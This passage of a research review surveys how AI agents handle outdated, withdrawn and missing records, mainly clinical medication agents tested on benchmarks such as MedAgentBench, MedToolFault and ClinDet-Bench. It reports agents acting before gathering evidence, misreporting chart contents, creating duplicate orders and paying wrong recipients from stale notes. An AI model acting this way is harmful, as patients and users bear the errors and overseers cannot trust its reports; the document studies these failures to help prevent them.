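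The prescription was genuine and the agent copied it correctly, so a check when it was saved would have found nothing wrong. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that deleting a source record may not remove its influence from summaries derived from it. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested five major memory systems by storing a withdrawn policy together with its replacement, and none enforced the withdrawal in every case. When they failed, the systems either never recorded the withdrawal, recorded it where the application couldn't see it, or showed it but still returned the old policy.

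### A misfiled pharmacy record

*When Evidence Changes* (Chu, 2026) recreated this situation with real intensive-care records from a public US database. For each patient, an agent received medication orders, a problem list, laboratory results and someone else's pharmacy record, then wrote a medication list for the staff taking over the patient's care. Chu then withdrew the pharmacy record as misfiled and asked for the list again.

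Chu compared four ways of handling the change:

- **Re-reading** keeps no notes. The model receives the current records with every request.
- **Caching** saves the facts extracted from each record and repeats the extraction only for a record that changes.
- **Rebuilding** writes every fact and summary again after any change.
- **Local repair** rewrites only the notes that depend on the changed record, including the overall summary.

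The two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, are small by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters each. Chu ran the test on eight patients whose records had also been used to develop it, each with a shorter and a longer chart, and on 20 held-out patients. Across four methods and two models, this gave 288 medication lists after the withdrawal, none of which included the withdrawn drug.

This result mainly confirms that the deletion step worked. Every method removed the misfiled record, or the notes made from it, before the model wrote the next list, so the model could only have made the error by inventing the drug. Chu points this out and adds that no run left the notes in place after a withdrawal for comparison. The 288 lists also came from only 28 patients. For any one method and model, zero errors in 20 held-out patients is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 17%.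 The deletion step still matters because the five memory systems did not always carry it out.

Chu also tested whether deletion would remove a drug that should stay on the list. In this version of the test, the misfiled record named a drug that the patient's own orders also listed. The drug correctly stayed on the list for 18 or 19 of the 20 held-out patients, whichever method and model Chu used.

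### A changed dose

A replaced record is harder to handle than a withdrawn one, because the agent has to drop the old value and use the new one. For each of 13 patients, Chu replaced one pharmacy order with a version that doubled the strength. The doubled doses were invented, so the test measures copying, not clinical judgment. This test left out caching but added two controls. One discarded the affected notes without rewriting them, and the other kept the old notes in use. The table shows the number of patients out of 13, with Qwen's result before Mistral's.

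| Method | Listed the new dose | Kept all other drugs | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-reading | 13, 13 | 9, 10 | 9, 10 |
| Rebuilding | 8, 9 | 12, 12 | 7, 8 |
| Local repair | 9, 8 | 12, 12 | 8, 7 |
| Discarding affected notes | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Keeping old notes | 0, 0 | 12, 11 | 0, 0 |

Re-reading always picked up the new dose but left out other drugs more often than local repair did, so its overall success was only slightly higher. The difference was not statistically significant for either model. When the old notes stayed in use, both models listed the old dose for eight of the 13 patients, which is the study's best evidence that leaving old notes in use does harm.

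Rebuilding and local repair both brought the notes up to date. In all 18 cases where these methods missed the new dose, the model had received text containing it but left the drug off the list. In 16 of the 18, it had also left the drug off before the change. The weakness was therefore in how small models turn a set of notes into a complete list.

Chu repeated the dose test on eight new patients and on 11 of the held-out ones. Re-reading again picked up every new dose, while local repair picked up 11 of 19 with Qwen and 16 of 19 with Mistral. None of the four planned comparisons reached significance, but with eight patients the test could have detected only a very large difference. In a later exploratory run with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, re-reading did significantly better in two of three patient groups, but in only one after correction for multiple tests. Re-reading is probably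 better at picking up changes, but the study is too small to show that it produces better medication lists.

### What notes and re-reading cost

In Chu's misfiled-record test, re-reading the records took less work than keeping notes, although the usual argument for notes is that they save work. Chu measured the work in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write and that companies usually charge by. For the 20 held-out patients, Qwen used an average of 1,827 tokens per patient with re-reading, 4,129 with caching, 7,375 with local repair and 9,717 with rebuilding. Updating the notes by local repair took only a fifth to a tenth as many tokens as rebuilding them. But making the notes in the first place took far more tokens than the update, and the finished notes were longer than the records they summarized.

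A simplified version of Chu's accounting shows when notes could pay off. After *k* further requests,

extra cost of notes = *F* + *k* × *d*

*F* is the fixed number of tokens used to make and update the notes, and *d* is the number of tokens per request when using the notes minus the number when reading the records. The notes can save tokens overall only if *d* is negative. Chu tried 20 further requests with 12 combinations of model, chart size and method, and *d* was positive in 11 of them. In the other one, *F* was 8,213 tokens and each request saved 12.6, so it would have taken about 652 requests to offset *F*. That saving came from notes that were missing some laboratory results because the extraction had stopped at its length limit.

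The result changed when Chu added the same patients' laboratory results, vital signs and nursing charts, bringing the records to about 10,000 tokens. All three kinds of notes then became cheaper than re-reading everything after 2 to 14 requests. Part of this saving was again an artifact, because 225 of the 520 extractions from added documents at the two longest chart sizes hit the length limit, so some of their content never reached the notes. The saving also depends on pricing, since some companies charge less for text that repeats the previous request. If repeated text cost a tenth of the normal price, none of Qwen's notes would have become cheaper than re-reading everything within 20 requests.

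At every chart length, re-reading only the records permitted for the task used the fewest tokens. For a medication list, those were the pharmacy records. On the longest charts, this method used about 5% of the tokens that full re-reading did. The study's design made this result likely, because Chu lengthened the charts only with documents that the agent could not use for the task. The reduction would be smaller for a patient with years of pharmacy records. Filtering can also leave out relevant records. An agent that reads only pharmacy records won't find Mrs. Lind's ibuprofen if it is mentioned only in a nursing note.

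### Checking for changes before an action goes through

Re-reading still leaves a short interval in which a record can change. Suppose the agent reads Mrs. Lind's January order at 9:00 and drafts a renewal. A clerk enters the new 2.5 mg dose at 9:01, and the agent submits its order at 9:02. A commit check is meant to catch such changes. The software saves the version number of every record and note the agent read. When the agent submits the order, the software compares those numbers with the current ones and blocks the order if any has changed.

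Chu built such a commit check and confirmed with scripted tests that it blocked an action after a relevant change and ignored unrelated ones. In the experiments with models, it never blocked anything because no record changed between reading and acting. It let through every outdated dose from the runs that kept old notes in use, since those notes were already out of date when the agent read them. A commit check doesn't test whether a note is true, whether its source still supports it, or whether the agent should have used that source. It would also miss new information that hasn't reached the record, such as the cardiologist's letter if it were still in the mail.

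*Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (2026) describes a broader check called PlanFence. Before an agent acts, it contacts the owners of the records that the plan depends on and fetches any records that have changed. It then lets the action proceed, allows one new plan, or blocks the action. This would catch a note whose source had changed earlier, as long as the plan listed that source.

Many repair methods depend on a notice that something has changed, but sometimes none comes, as with the drugs that doctors stopped at VA. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *When Nothing Announces the Change*, tested agents on simulated everyday apps whose data changed without warning between sessions. In one example, an agent repays a friend whom it identified by phone number. The number later passes to somebody else, and the agent, relying on its saved note, sends the money to the old recipient.

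On 700 tasks, an agent that relied on its notes succeeded 83.4% of the time when nothing had changed and 18.4% after an unannounced change. Without notes, it succeeded 68.9% of the time. In 849 attempts at tasks that required an action, the agent with notes acted on the wrong target 143 times after the change, and the agent without notes did so once.

Ren and Zhang then stored each note with the facts it was based on, and had software look those facts up again before the agent reused the note. The success rate after a change rose to 70.6%, the number of wrong targets fell to one, and each success cost about a quarter less than working without notes. The researchers had written these lookups by hand for each type of task. When the model wrote its own lookups for 87 unfamiliar tasks, it succeeded about as often as it did without notes (55.9% versus 55.2%), but at a lower cost.

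In a separate simulation, checking saved nearly half the work when an answer depended on one or a few facts, but saved nothing when it depended on all of them. Checking therefore suits a single prescription renewal, which depends on a few facts such as the dose and the kidney result. A full medication list depends on every entry, so checking it amounts to rereading it.

### Conclusions that rest on an old fact

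A note can also become wrong without any record directly contradicting it. Suppose the agent noted two years ago that Mrs. Lind could take ibuprofen for her knees, because she wasn't on a blood thinner. When she starts apixaban, which is a blood thinner, that reason no longer holds, but the new order doesn't mention ibuprofen.

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) tested an agent that decided which of a set of interdependent objects to publish, a setting modeled on software supply chains. Everything in its memory had been accurate when written. The agent still published 55% of the faulty objects one step away from the original failure and 71% of those three or more steps away.

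One remedy is to record which notes depend on which facts, so that when a fact changes, the system can find the notes that may need to change too. *PACMI* (2026) does this and keeps the old notes as history. Mrs. Lind's new prescription shouldn't cast doubt on everything in her file, though, so the system also has to judge which linked notes are affected. In *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have a model judge, for each link, whether the conclusion would still hold if the fact were no longer true. Their system, StateGraph, withdraws a conclusion only if it would not hold and nothing else supports it. When they instead marked every linked conclusion as outdated, the share of sound conclusions wrongly withdrawn rose from 5% to 25%.

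StateGraph scored 79.5 for finding the right conclusions to revise on 50 cases that Wang and colleagues wrote themselves, compared with 64.3 for an earlier system, CUPMem. On a larger test by other researchers, the two scored almost the same, at 52.0% and 51.7%. StateGraph's clear advantage so far is that it uses about a seventh as many tokens per case as CUPMem.

### Agents that have the new fact but act on the old one

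That larger test is STALE, the set of 400 scenarios on which Sun and He tried their method of checking drafts against stored facts. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, wrote each scenario around a change that the user never announces. A user says early on that they bike to work every day. Months later, the same user mentions a broken leg. The agent then faces three requests:

- a direct question about whether the user still bikes to work
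- a request that assumes the old fact, such as a maintenance plan for the bike they ride daily
- an open-ended request, such as a commuting plan for the week

The open-ended request is closest to an agent's ordinary work because it gives no hint that a fact has changed. The table gives the share of good responses, averaged over direct changes to a fact and indirect ones, such as the broken leg. CUPMem, a prototype by Chao and colleagues, checks which old notes are still valid whenever new information arrives. The last two rows come from Sun and He, who used a different model to grade the responses.

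| System | Direct question | False assumption | Open-ended request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with search | 45.3% | 17.0% | 56.3% | 39.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with search and repair | 71.5% | 71.3% | 78.0% | 73.6% |

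Failure to find the new information explains only part of this. LightMem, the best of the five existing memory systems that Chao and colleagues tested, failed 78.6% of the open-ended requests for which it had retrieved the new information. CUPMem nearly always identified the old fact as outdated, yet it usually planned as if that fact were still true.

Such errors are also hard to catch by reading the draft. When Sun and He had GPT-5.5 check draft responses for outdated assumptions, it found 88% of those in answers to direct questions and all of those in responses to requests that stated the assumption, but only 38% of those in open-ended plans.

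As a side effect, their repair method rewrote 80% of the responses in which nothing was out of date, mostly to add a confirmation question. A version that only corrected errors rewrote 3% of them and still scored 72.3% overall, so it would suit a busy clinic better. Sun and He also report 87.9% for a variant that sees all three requests at once, which a working agent wouldn't, and they treat this figure as an upper limit. On a harder set of 120 scenarios, the repair did not improve results.

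In *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted the indirect half of STALE to an agent that rejoins a team after its work has moved on. Their system checks each saved note against what happened in the meantime before the agent may use it. With this check, Gemini 3 Flash scored 88.8%, compared with 70.3% for the best alternative tested on the same model. A Qwen model rose from 30.0% to 52.3%, and a DeepSeek model from 26.9% to 54.4%. The check brought no consistent gain on another test in which updates were explicit. On a small subset with the Qwen model, CUPMem scored 80.6%, compared with 58.9% for the check, but used four times as many tokens. CUPMem also handled 75% of the open-ended requests, twice its rate with GPT-4o-mini. The setups differ, but much of CUPMem's weakness on those requests with GPT-4o-mini was probably due to that older model, which wrote its responses.

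Stronger models help but haven't removed the problem. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three other models recognized conflicts in memory more reliably than they acted on them. No published test of this kind appears to cover the strongest models available in late 2026, and nobody has repeated Chu's medication test on a frontier model. Such a model would probably leave fewer drugs off a list, which was the main error in Chu's dose test, but it could not tell from an old note alone that the pharmacy had withdrawn the record the note was based on.

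### When to keep notes and when to re-read

Notes are most useful when looking something up again is impractical. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* points out that some checks are slow, metered or limited in number, and that an agent that repeats them all gains little from having a memory. Charts can also be too long to read for every request.

But an agent's notes can deteriorate even if no record changes. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) followed a GPT-4o-mini agent that kept a notebook about a user. The notebook contained the user's preferred cosmetics brand, but the agent had relabeled the brand as a "store," so it answered a question about cosmetics with a neighbor's favorite. Later, a single update deleted 86 notes and left five. An agent that rereads the original records can still misread them, but it can't lose them by updating its notes.

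For the 20 held-out patients, agents working from notes were no more likely than agents that re-read the records to list a drug from a record that the task didn't permit. Chu had predicted that they would do so more often, because the notes turned every mention of a drug into a "medication" fact. Early runs with Qwen fit this prediction.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) argues that the need to check a memory depends on the action the agent will base on it as well as on the memory itself. If the agent misremembers which pharmacy branch Mrs. Lind prefers, she makes an extra trip, but if it misremembers her dose, she could bleed or have a stroke. Her current orders take up a few hundred tokens at most, so re-reading them before each renewal is a tiny burden compared with that risk. The agent could still keep a note that a cardiologist at another hospital also prescribes for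 her, since the clinic's own chart might never show this. If the note is out of date, the agent only makes one unnecessary inquiry.

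## Clinical agents given stale, partial and conflicting replies

Re-reading Mrs. Lind's orders before a renewal protects her only if the agent searches properly and the record system returns the right entries. The agent might use an old kidney result because it didn't sort by date. The system might also return an outdated result, only part of her history or another patient's test. Researchers have measured both kinds of error in simulated patient-record systems.

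### Missing the latest result

Much of this research uses MedAgentBench, a set of 300 tasks that physicians wrote for agents working in a simulated record system with 100 patients. In one task, the agent checks a patient's latest potassium level and orders potassium if the level is low.

Mantravadi, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026), in *ART*, examined agents' wrong answers to these tasks. Some agents reported finding no recent potassium level when the record contained one. Others returned an older value when they left the "sort" parameter out of their search. If Mrs. Lind's kidney function was normal last year and poor last week, an agent that omits the parameter could rely on last year's result even though her record is up to date.

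When instructed to sort by date, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered all 200 lookup questions in a new test correctly, up from baseline scores of 42.5% and 54.5%. Both models are old, and they still did badly on harder tasks. They got 28% and 64% of 24-hour averages right, and 32% and 38% of tasks that required judging a result and deciding whether to order treatment.

A search can also return only part of what the agent needs. In *MedAgentBench v2*, Chen, Postelnik and colleagues raised GPT-4.1's score on the original tasks to 91% with a new prompt and better tools. To save tokens, they limited each search to 200 results, but the grading software could read up to 5,000. They think this limit caused some of the remaining errors.

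They then added notes about past failures to the prompt, and the score rose to 98%. One instruction, for example, was to order a new HbA1c test, which measures long-term blood sugar, if the last one was more than a year old. The instruction didn't cover patients with no result, so the agent sometimes ordered the test and sometimes didn't. They added a note to treat a missing result like an old one.

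*FHIR-AgentBench* (2025) reports other retrieval errors. Agents searched the wrong type of record, made their searches too narrow, or filtered laboratory results by written name instead of standard code. For questions about medication, they consistently failed to follow the link from an order to the related record.

### Correct orders that hide a skipped check

An agent can skip a search and still place the right order. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested whether graders detect this by introducing one error into each of 416 copies of 193 correct MedAgentBench runs. Thirty-eight copies omitted the laboratory search that should have come before an order but left the order unchanged. MedAgentBench's own grader accepted all 38.

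Ghafouri also had six language models judge the runs. When they saw only the task and the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs as faulty and couldn't detect errors that left the answer unchanged. When they also saw the agent's requests and the record system's replies, they flagged only 7% of the correct runs and caught far more errors. Adding the agent's reasoning made them worse at detecting when the agent had misreported a value. In nine of 40 verdicts that Ghafouri reviewed, the judge noted that the reported value contradicted the record but still rated the run safe.

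A rule-based checker combined with a majority vote of the judges caught 97% of the inserted errors. That figure is probably too high, because Ghafouri designed both the errors and the checker. The checker flagged only nine of the 587 unaltered runs that passed the original grader. In all nine, the agent correctly placed no order but never looked up the result that justified its decision. A quarter of all 1,260 unaltered runs, including those the grader rejected, broke at least one of the checker's rules, and missing laboratory checks were among the most common problems.

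### Six kinds of fault

The record system worked properly in these tests. Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) deliberately made it unreliable in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*. Their benchmark, MedToolFault, uses 255 MedAgentBench tasks for testing, 60 of which require a change to the patient's record. They ran each task without faults and then again with each fault that could apply to it, which gave 806 faulted runs per agent.

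| Fault | What the agent encounters | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Changed interface | The system rejects a search parameter, but its published description lists the one that works | 152 |
| Temporary failure | The system returns a service error | 255 |
| Stale reply | The system returns an outdated test result | 71 |
| Wrong patient | The system returns another patient's results | 104 |
| Conflicting sources | A stored preliminary result conflicts with the authoritative record | 104 |
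| Unclear outcome | The agent submits an order and the reply doesn't show whether it took effect | 120 |

The order had taken effect in half of the runs with an unclear outcome, but the agent received the same message whether or not it had.

MedAgentBench originally checked the contents of an order without carrying it out, so it couldn't show whether an agent had created an order twice. MedToolFault carries out the orders and then inspects the record. A run counts as a safe success only if

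correct answer **and** required changes made **and** no forbidden changes made

Suppose Mrs. Lind's agent has to create one renewal at 2.5 mg. If it creates no order, the run fails, but the agent has made no forbidden change. If it creates two orders or writes in another patient's chart, the run fails and also counts as unsafe. "Unsafe" here means that the agent broke a rule about the record, which may or may not harm a patient.

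Zhan and colleagues tested nine agents built on eight small open models, one of which ran in two modes. Without protection, the agents failed between 32% and 68% of the faulted runs on tasks they had solved without faults. These figures include runs in which the agent never made the request that would have triggered the fault.

### How MedGuard checks a reply

MedGuard is software that sits between the agent and the record system. It uses only functions that are also available to the agent, and it can't see the benchmark's answers. When the agent requests test results, MedGuard:

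1. looks up the correct search parameter if the system rejects the agent's, and retries a limited number of times after a temporary error
2. fetches the results again from the source that the benchmark designates as authoritative
3. follows the links to any further pages of results
4. checks that each result belongs to the right patient and is for the right test
5. keeps results marked final, amended or corrected, which excludes preliminary ones
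6. returns them in the order and number the agent requested

If MedGuard can't verify the results, it returns a general error message. It doesn't infer date requirements that the agent left out, so it may not help an agent that failed to sort.

Orders need a different check because repeating an order, unlike repeating a search, may do harm by creating a duplicate. Before MedGuard submits Mrs. Lind's renewal, it lists any matching orders already in her record. If the reply leaves the outcome unclear, it lists them again and compares the two lists. If there is one new matching order, the renewal took effect, so MedGuard doesn't send it again. If there is none, it sends the renewal once more. If there are several, or it can't complete the check, it leaves the outcome unresolved.

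With MedGuard, none of the nine agents created a duplicate order in the 60 runs per agent in which the order had taken effect despite the unclear reply, though that doesn't mean they all completed the order correctly. Qwen3-8B, with its step-by-step "thinking" mode on, created five duplicates when unprotected and 51 under a policy of simply trying again. Llama and Phi created no duplicates even without MedGuard, but both did poorly overall.

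The table shows the percentage of runs that were safe successes. The last column gives the gain in percentage points on tasks that the agent had solved without faults, with each task weighted equally.

| Agent | No faults, unprotected | Faults, unprotected | Faults, with MedGuard | Gain on solvable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 87.8 | 44.8 | 88.6 | 46.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, not thinking | 52.9 | 22.8 | 43.4 | 44.7 |
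| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.1 | 29.5 | 52.6 | 41.7 |
| Phi-4-mini | 23.5 | 6.7 | 14.1 | 32.5 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 70.2 | 47.5 | 75.6 | 21.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.3 | 51.2 | 75.9 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.3 | 7.6 | 13.5 | 20.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 59.2 | 37.5 | 46.0 | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.0 | 25.3 | 32.6 | 13.7 |

All nine gains were statistically distinguishable from zero, but some are based on few tasks. Llama solved only 34 of the 255 tasks when there were no faults. For Qwen2.5-14B, the gain was no longer clear when Zhan and colleagues counted every task.

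### Instructions compared with built-in checks

Zhan and colleagues tested whether telling an agent to check everything would bring the same benefit. They gave some agents a checklist for verifying the patient's identity, the evidence and the outcome of each order, along with access to the same functions that MedGuard uses. For another group, software fetched the authoritative records and attached them to the replies, but the agents had to interpret them. The table gives the percentage of faulted runs that were safe successes.

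| Model | No help | Checklist | Records attached | MedGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.8 | 51.2 | 56.7 | 71.8 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 49.0 | 59.9 | 57.6 | 79.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 70.0 | 69.4 | 71.0 | 92.2 |

The checklist improved Ministral's results by about 11 points but had no effect on Qwen3.5 or GPT-OSS. Attaching the records made little difference to those two models, so they needed more than access to the right information. MedGuard did much better than the checklist with all three models but had no clear advantage with a fourth, Llama.

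MedGuard also makes extra requests to the record system, which could have given it an unfair advantage. Zhan and colleagues therefore limited every agent to 12 requests per run, counting MedGuard's own, and the same three models still gained 14 to 21 points compared with no help. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), a test of agents with unreliable tools, likewise found that failures had more to do with agents missing problems and recovering badly than with how many requests they made.

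Instructions did better on a separate set of 100 questions about real hospital records, which the agent only had to look up. The faults here included partial patient histories. Over 500 faulted runs, Qwen3.5 gave 89 correct answers without help, 108 with the checklist and 130 with MedGuard. GPT-OSS gave 133, 175 and 187. MedGuard had no statistically clear advantage over the checklist for any of the four models tested. For Ministral and Llama, it had no clear advantage over no help either.

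The instruction to sort by date worked perfectly in the MedAgentBench analysis, probably because it named the exact step that was missing. A general checklist is harder for a model to follow, because the model has to notice that something is wrong, work out which check applies and carry it out correctly. A clinic that knows about a specific error can first try an instruction that addresses it, but built-in checks look more dependable for faults the clinic can't predict.

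*GuardianAgentBench* (2026), which covers 580 scenarios in six fields, also supports this conclusion, although the advantage was smaller. Across six models, a guardrail built into the software beat instructions in the prompt by 2.8 to 7.7 points. The guardrail recovered about a fifth of the failures and had a false positive rate of 0.5%.

### Where MedGuard failed or did harm

With MedGuard, unsafe changes became less common for some agents and more common for others. Each agent had 202 faulted runs that required a change to the record. The number of these runs with an unsafe change fell from 36 to 13 for Qwen3.5, from 73 to 48 for Ministral and from 67 to 5 for Gemma, but rose from 125 to 174 for Llama and from 22 to 71 for Phi. It also rose for Qwen2.5-14B and for Qwen3-8B with thinking, which had the largest gain in safe successes. One possible reason is that an agent that gets past a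 fault goes on to attempt more orders, including wrong ones, and MedGuard checks only whether an order went through, not whether it was the right order.

The success rate can also rise while this problem gets worse. In a set of modified tasks, Ministral's safe successes rose by 23 points with MedGuard, but among the 504 runs that required a change, the number of unsafe runs rose from 172 to 307. The improvement came from tasks in which the agent was supposed to leave the record alone.

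The check on unclear orders works only if a new order is visible at once. When Zhan and colleagues temporarily hid a completed order from that check, all four models they tested failed all 60 runs. Under MedGuard's rule, an agent that finds no new order sends it again, which is wrong if the first order exists but is hidden. Real systems can have such delays, and an agent that renewed Mrs. Lind's apixaban this way could leave her with two orders.

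MedGuard also assumes that nobody else is changing the record. When another program created a matching order at the same time, GPT-OSS succeeded in 60 of 120 runs with MedGuard, compared with 3 without it. A pharmacist and an agent could likewise create matching orders if both handled the same renewal request.

The worst loss of performance came from an uninformative error message. The record system's original errors explained what was wrong with a search, but MedGuard replaced them with a general message that verification had failed. The agent then kept sending the same invalid request and never placed the order. In tasks that required an order based on outside hospital data, Qwen3.5's successes fell from 481 to 297 out of 732 runs with faults, and from 125 to 69 out of 138 runs without them. MedGuard avoided the problem at the Boston hospital, where an empty reply looked like a real answer,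 but its message didn't give the agent enough information to correct the search.

Qwen3.5's unsafe runs on these tasks fell from 12 to zero, so a report that counted only unsafe changes would have shown an improvement. On the same tasks, GPT-OSS's successes rose from 519 to 726 and its unsafe runs fell from 62 to zero. A clinic therefore can't assume that a safeguard that works with one model will work with another.

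The test setup may also explain some of MedGuard's success with temporary errors. The simulated error could hit one of MedGuard's own preliminary requests, so that the agent's request went through normally. When Zhan and colleagues aimed the error at the agent's request instead, GPT-OSS did 2.8 points worse with MedGuard than without it. Temporary errors made up almost a third of the faulted runs in the main test.

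A larger limitation is that the benchmark identifies the authoritative source for everyone, and that source is always right. If the cardiologist's letter hadn't reached Mrs. Lind's clinic, MedGuard would verify the January order for 5 mg and pass it on.

### Why a refresh helps

In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether fetching information again helps because the new information is correct. They used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Partway through a task, they showed a Qwen3-14B agent an outdated description of its surroundings. They then continued from the same point with and without a refresh, an extra "look" command that returned the current description.

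One version of the refresh carried out the command but hid the result from the agent. When the refresh came four actions after the outdated description, the normal version raised the success rate by 13.4 percentage points and the hidden-result version raised it by 10.5. Asking the agent to rethink its plan without looking again added only 1.5 points, which could have been chance. Ten tasks that would otherwise have failed succeeded with the normal refresh, and eight of those ten also succeeded with the hidden-result version.

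Much of the benefit therefore came from something other than the content of the new description. The extra step may have led the agent to abandon a failing approach. The agent had also taken four more actions by then, and their results may already have shown it what had changed. A prescription is different, because a hidden re-read could never reveal that Mrs. Lind's dose is now 2.5 mg. But if researchers compare re-reading only with doing nothing, they still can't tell how much of the gain came from the fresh record.

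An immediate refresh also did harm, making the agent fail six of 93 tasks that it would have completed with correct information. Xiao and colleagues then trained a program to predict when a refresh would help. On new tasks, it raised the overall success rate from 70.3% to 73.3% and never refreshed when the agent's information was correct. Refreshing selectively makes sense when each refresh interrupts a small model in the middle of a long task. There is less reason to avoid re-reading a dose just before ordering, since software can compare the dose with the draft order and interrupt the agent only if they differ.

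### Do larger models have the same problems?

The models in the MedGuard tests had at most about 20 billion parameters. Larger models are better at finding information in records, but they still make some of the same errors. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 long tasks adapted from real consultations between doctors. The best model, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of the tasks on a single try and an estimated 28% three times in a row.

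Failures to retrieve data made up 10% to 15% of the failed steps, depending on the model, while clinical reasoning failures accounted for about half. The two strongest models sometimes wrote an order in their notes but never created it in the record system. Claude Opus 4.6 also reported that a patient was not taking a type of stomach-acid drug when the chart listed one. GPT-5.5 searched more and was more likely to report what the chart contained.

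*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 656 cases, 98 of them in healthcare operations. In tasks that called for a single action, when agents acted, they did so before gathering all the required evidence 37% to 67% of the time, depending on the model and the software running it. When they gathered the evidence first, they nearly always carried out the action correctly.

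The researchers then made one decisive record unavailable in 43 of these cases. Three other models, from DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM, still acted about half the time. In nearly all the runs where they acted, the models called the tool that should have supplied the record. An explicit warning that missing evidence doesn't mean an action is safe had no clear effect.

A false reassurance had a larger effect and, unexpectedly, made the agents less likely to act. When the requester claimed to have already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory, the agents acted in 6 to 10 cases, down from 20 to 23. The claim conflicted with what the agents could find for themselves, and Lin and colleagues conclude that this conflict made the agents more cautious than the missing record alone did.

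## Deciding, asking or deferring when patient data are missing

When Lin and colleagues hid a decisive record, three models still acted about half the time. But an agent that abstained whenever something was missing would finish very little work, because patient records nearly always lack something. In the French prostate cancer cases, more than half of the values that Dameron and colleagues needed were unknown. Such an agent would also often stop unnecessarily, because many missing items can't change the decision.

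### When a missing item matters

*ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the CHADS2 score, which estimates stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation. A patient gets one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke or a brief, stroke-like attack. A total of 2 or more means high risk.

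Suppose Mrs. Lind has just learned she has atrial fibrillation, and her clinic's agent works out her stroke risk score. She is 82, which gives her one point. Her chart mentions an earlier stroke, which adds two, rules out heart failure and high blood pressure, and contains nothing about diabetes. Her score is 3 if she doesn't have diabetes and 4 if she does. She is at high risk either way, so the agent can report that without asking about diabetes.

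Now suppose she never had a stroke, and her chart still doesn't show whether she has diabetes. Her score is 1 without diabetes and 2 with it, so the agent has to ask before it can tell whether she counts as high risk.

Watanabe and colleagues turn this into a general rule. Let *S*<sub>min</sub> be the total if every unknown item adds as little as possible, *S*<sub>max</sub> the total if every unknown item adds as much as possible, and *T* the threshold. The available facts are enough if

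*S*<sub>min</sub> ≥ *T* or *S*<sub>max</sub> < *T*

and not enough if

*S*<sub>min</sub> < *T* ≤ *S*<sub>max</sub>

They call a case "determinable" if the facts are enough to decide it. A program that makes the closed-world assumption calculates only *S*<sub>min</sub>, because it treats every unknown condition as absent. It would give the second Mrs. Lind a score of 1 without showing that diabetes could change the result.

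Ordinary software can calculate both totals, so a clinic needn't rely on a language model for this step. But both totals will be wrong if a known item is out of date, for example if the entry "no earlier stroke" is two years old and the patient had a stroke last month. Which missing items matter also depends on the scoring rule. A newer version of the score, CHA2DS2-VASc, gives two points instead of one for being 75 or older, so an agent using the wrong version could ask about the wrong things.

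### Can models tell the difference?

ClinDet-Bench uses 16 scoring systems with clear thresholds, including CHADS2 and the Apgar score for newborns. A physician wrote and checked 94 short cases, of which 32 covered every item, 30 lacked items that couldn't change the result, and 32 lacked items that could. The model had to answer "met," "not met" or "unable to determine."

Watanabe and colleagues first asked each of eight models to explain the scoring systems, then tested it only on those it had explained correctly, so wrong answers were unlikely to come from ignorance of the rules. They used a plain prompt, a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and a cautious prompt. The cautious prompt also asked for reasoning, told the model to choose "unable to determine" if unsure, and warned that its user would go to prison for any mistakes.

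With complete information, the models got 93% to 100% of the cases right. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when information was missing.

| Model | Gap can't change result, plain prompt | Gap can't change result, cautious prompt | Gap can change result, plain prompt | Gap can change result, cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85 | 85 | 11 | 57 |
| o3-pro | 97 | 97 | 34 | 47 |
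| GPT-4o | 82 | 86 | 57 | 70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 100 | 43 | 67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93 | 93 | 57 | 77 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81 | 62 | 64 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89 | 89 | 32 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 72 | 62 | 69 |

The models were much worse at recognizing cases they couldn't answer than at answering those they could. Across all models and prompts, those that did better at one tended to do worse at the other (correlation −0.45). But when the cautious prompt replaced the plain one, every model recognized more of the cases it couldn't answer, and only Llama and DeepSeek-R1 got worse at answering the rest. These figures don't support Watanabe and colleagues' conclusion that reducing premature answers inevitably increases needless abstention. Each percentage is based on 21 to 32 cases, so a single case moves it by 3 to 5 points.

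Most wrong answers to the step-by-step prompt (102 of 125) came from assuming plausible values for the missing items. In one case, Gemini 3 Pro was scoring the severity of a patient's pancreatitis. Four of the eight items were known and added no points, and the threshold was 3. Its response noted that four laboratory values were missing and that at least three of them would have to be abnormal to reach the threshold, but it still answered "not met," on the grounds that the known results looked good.

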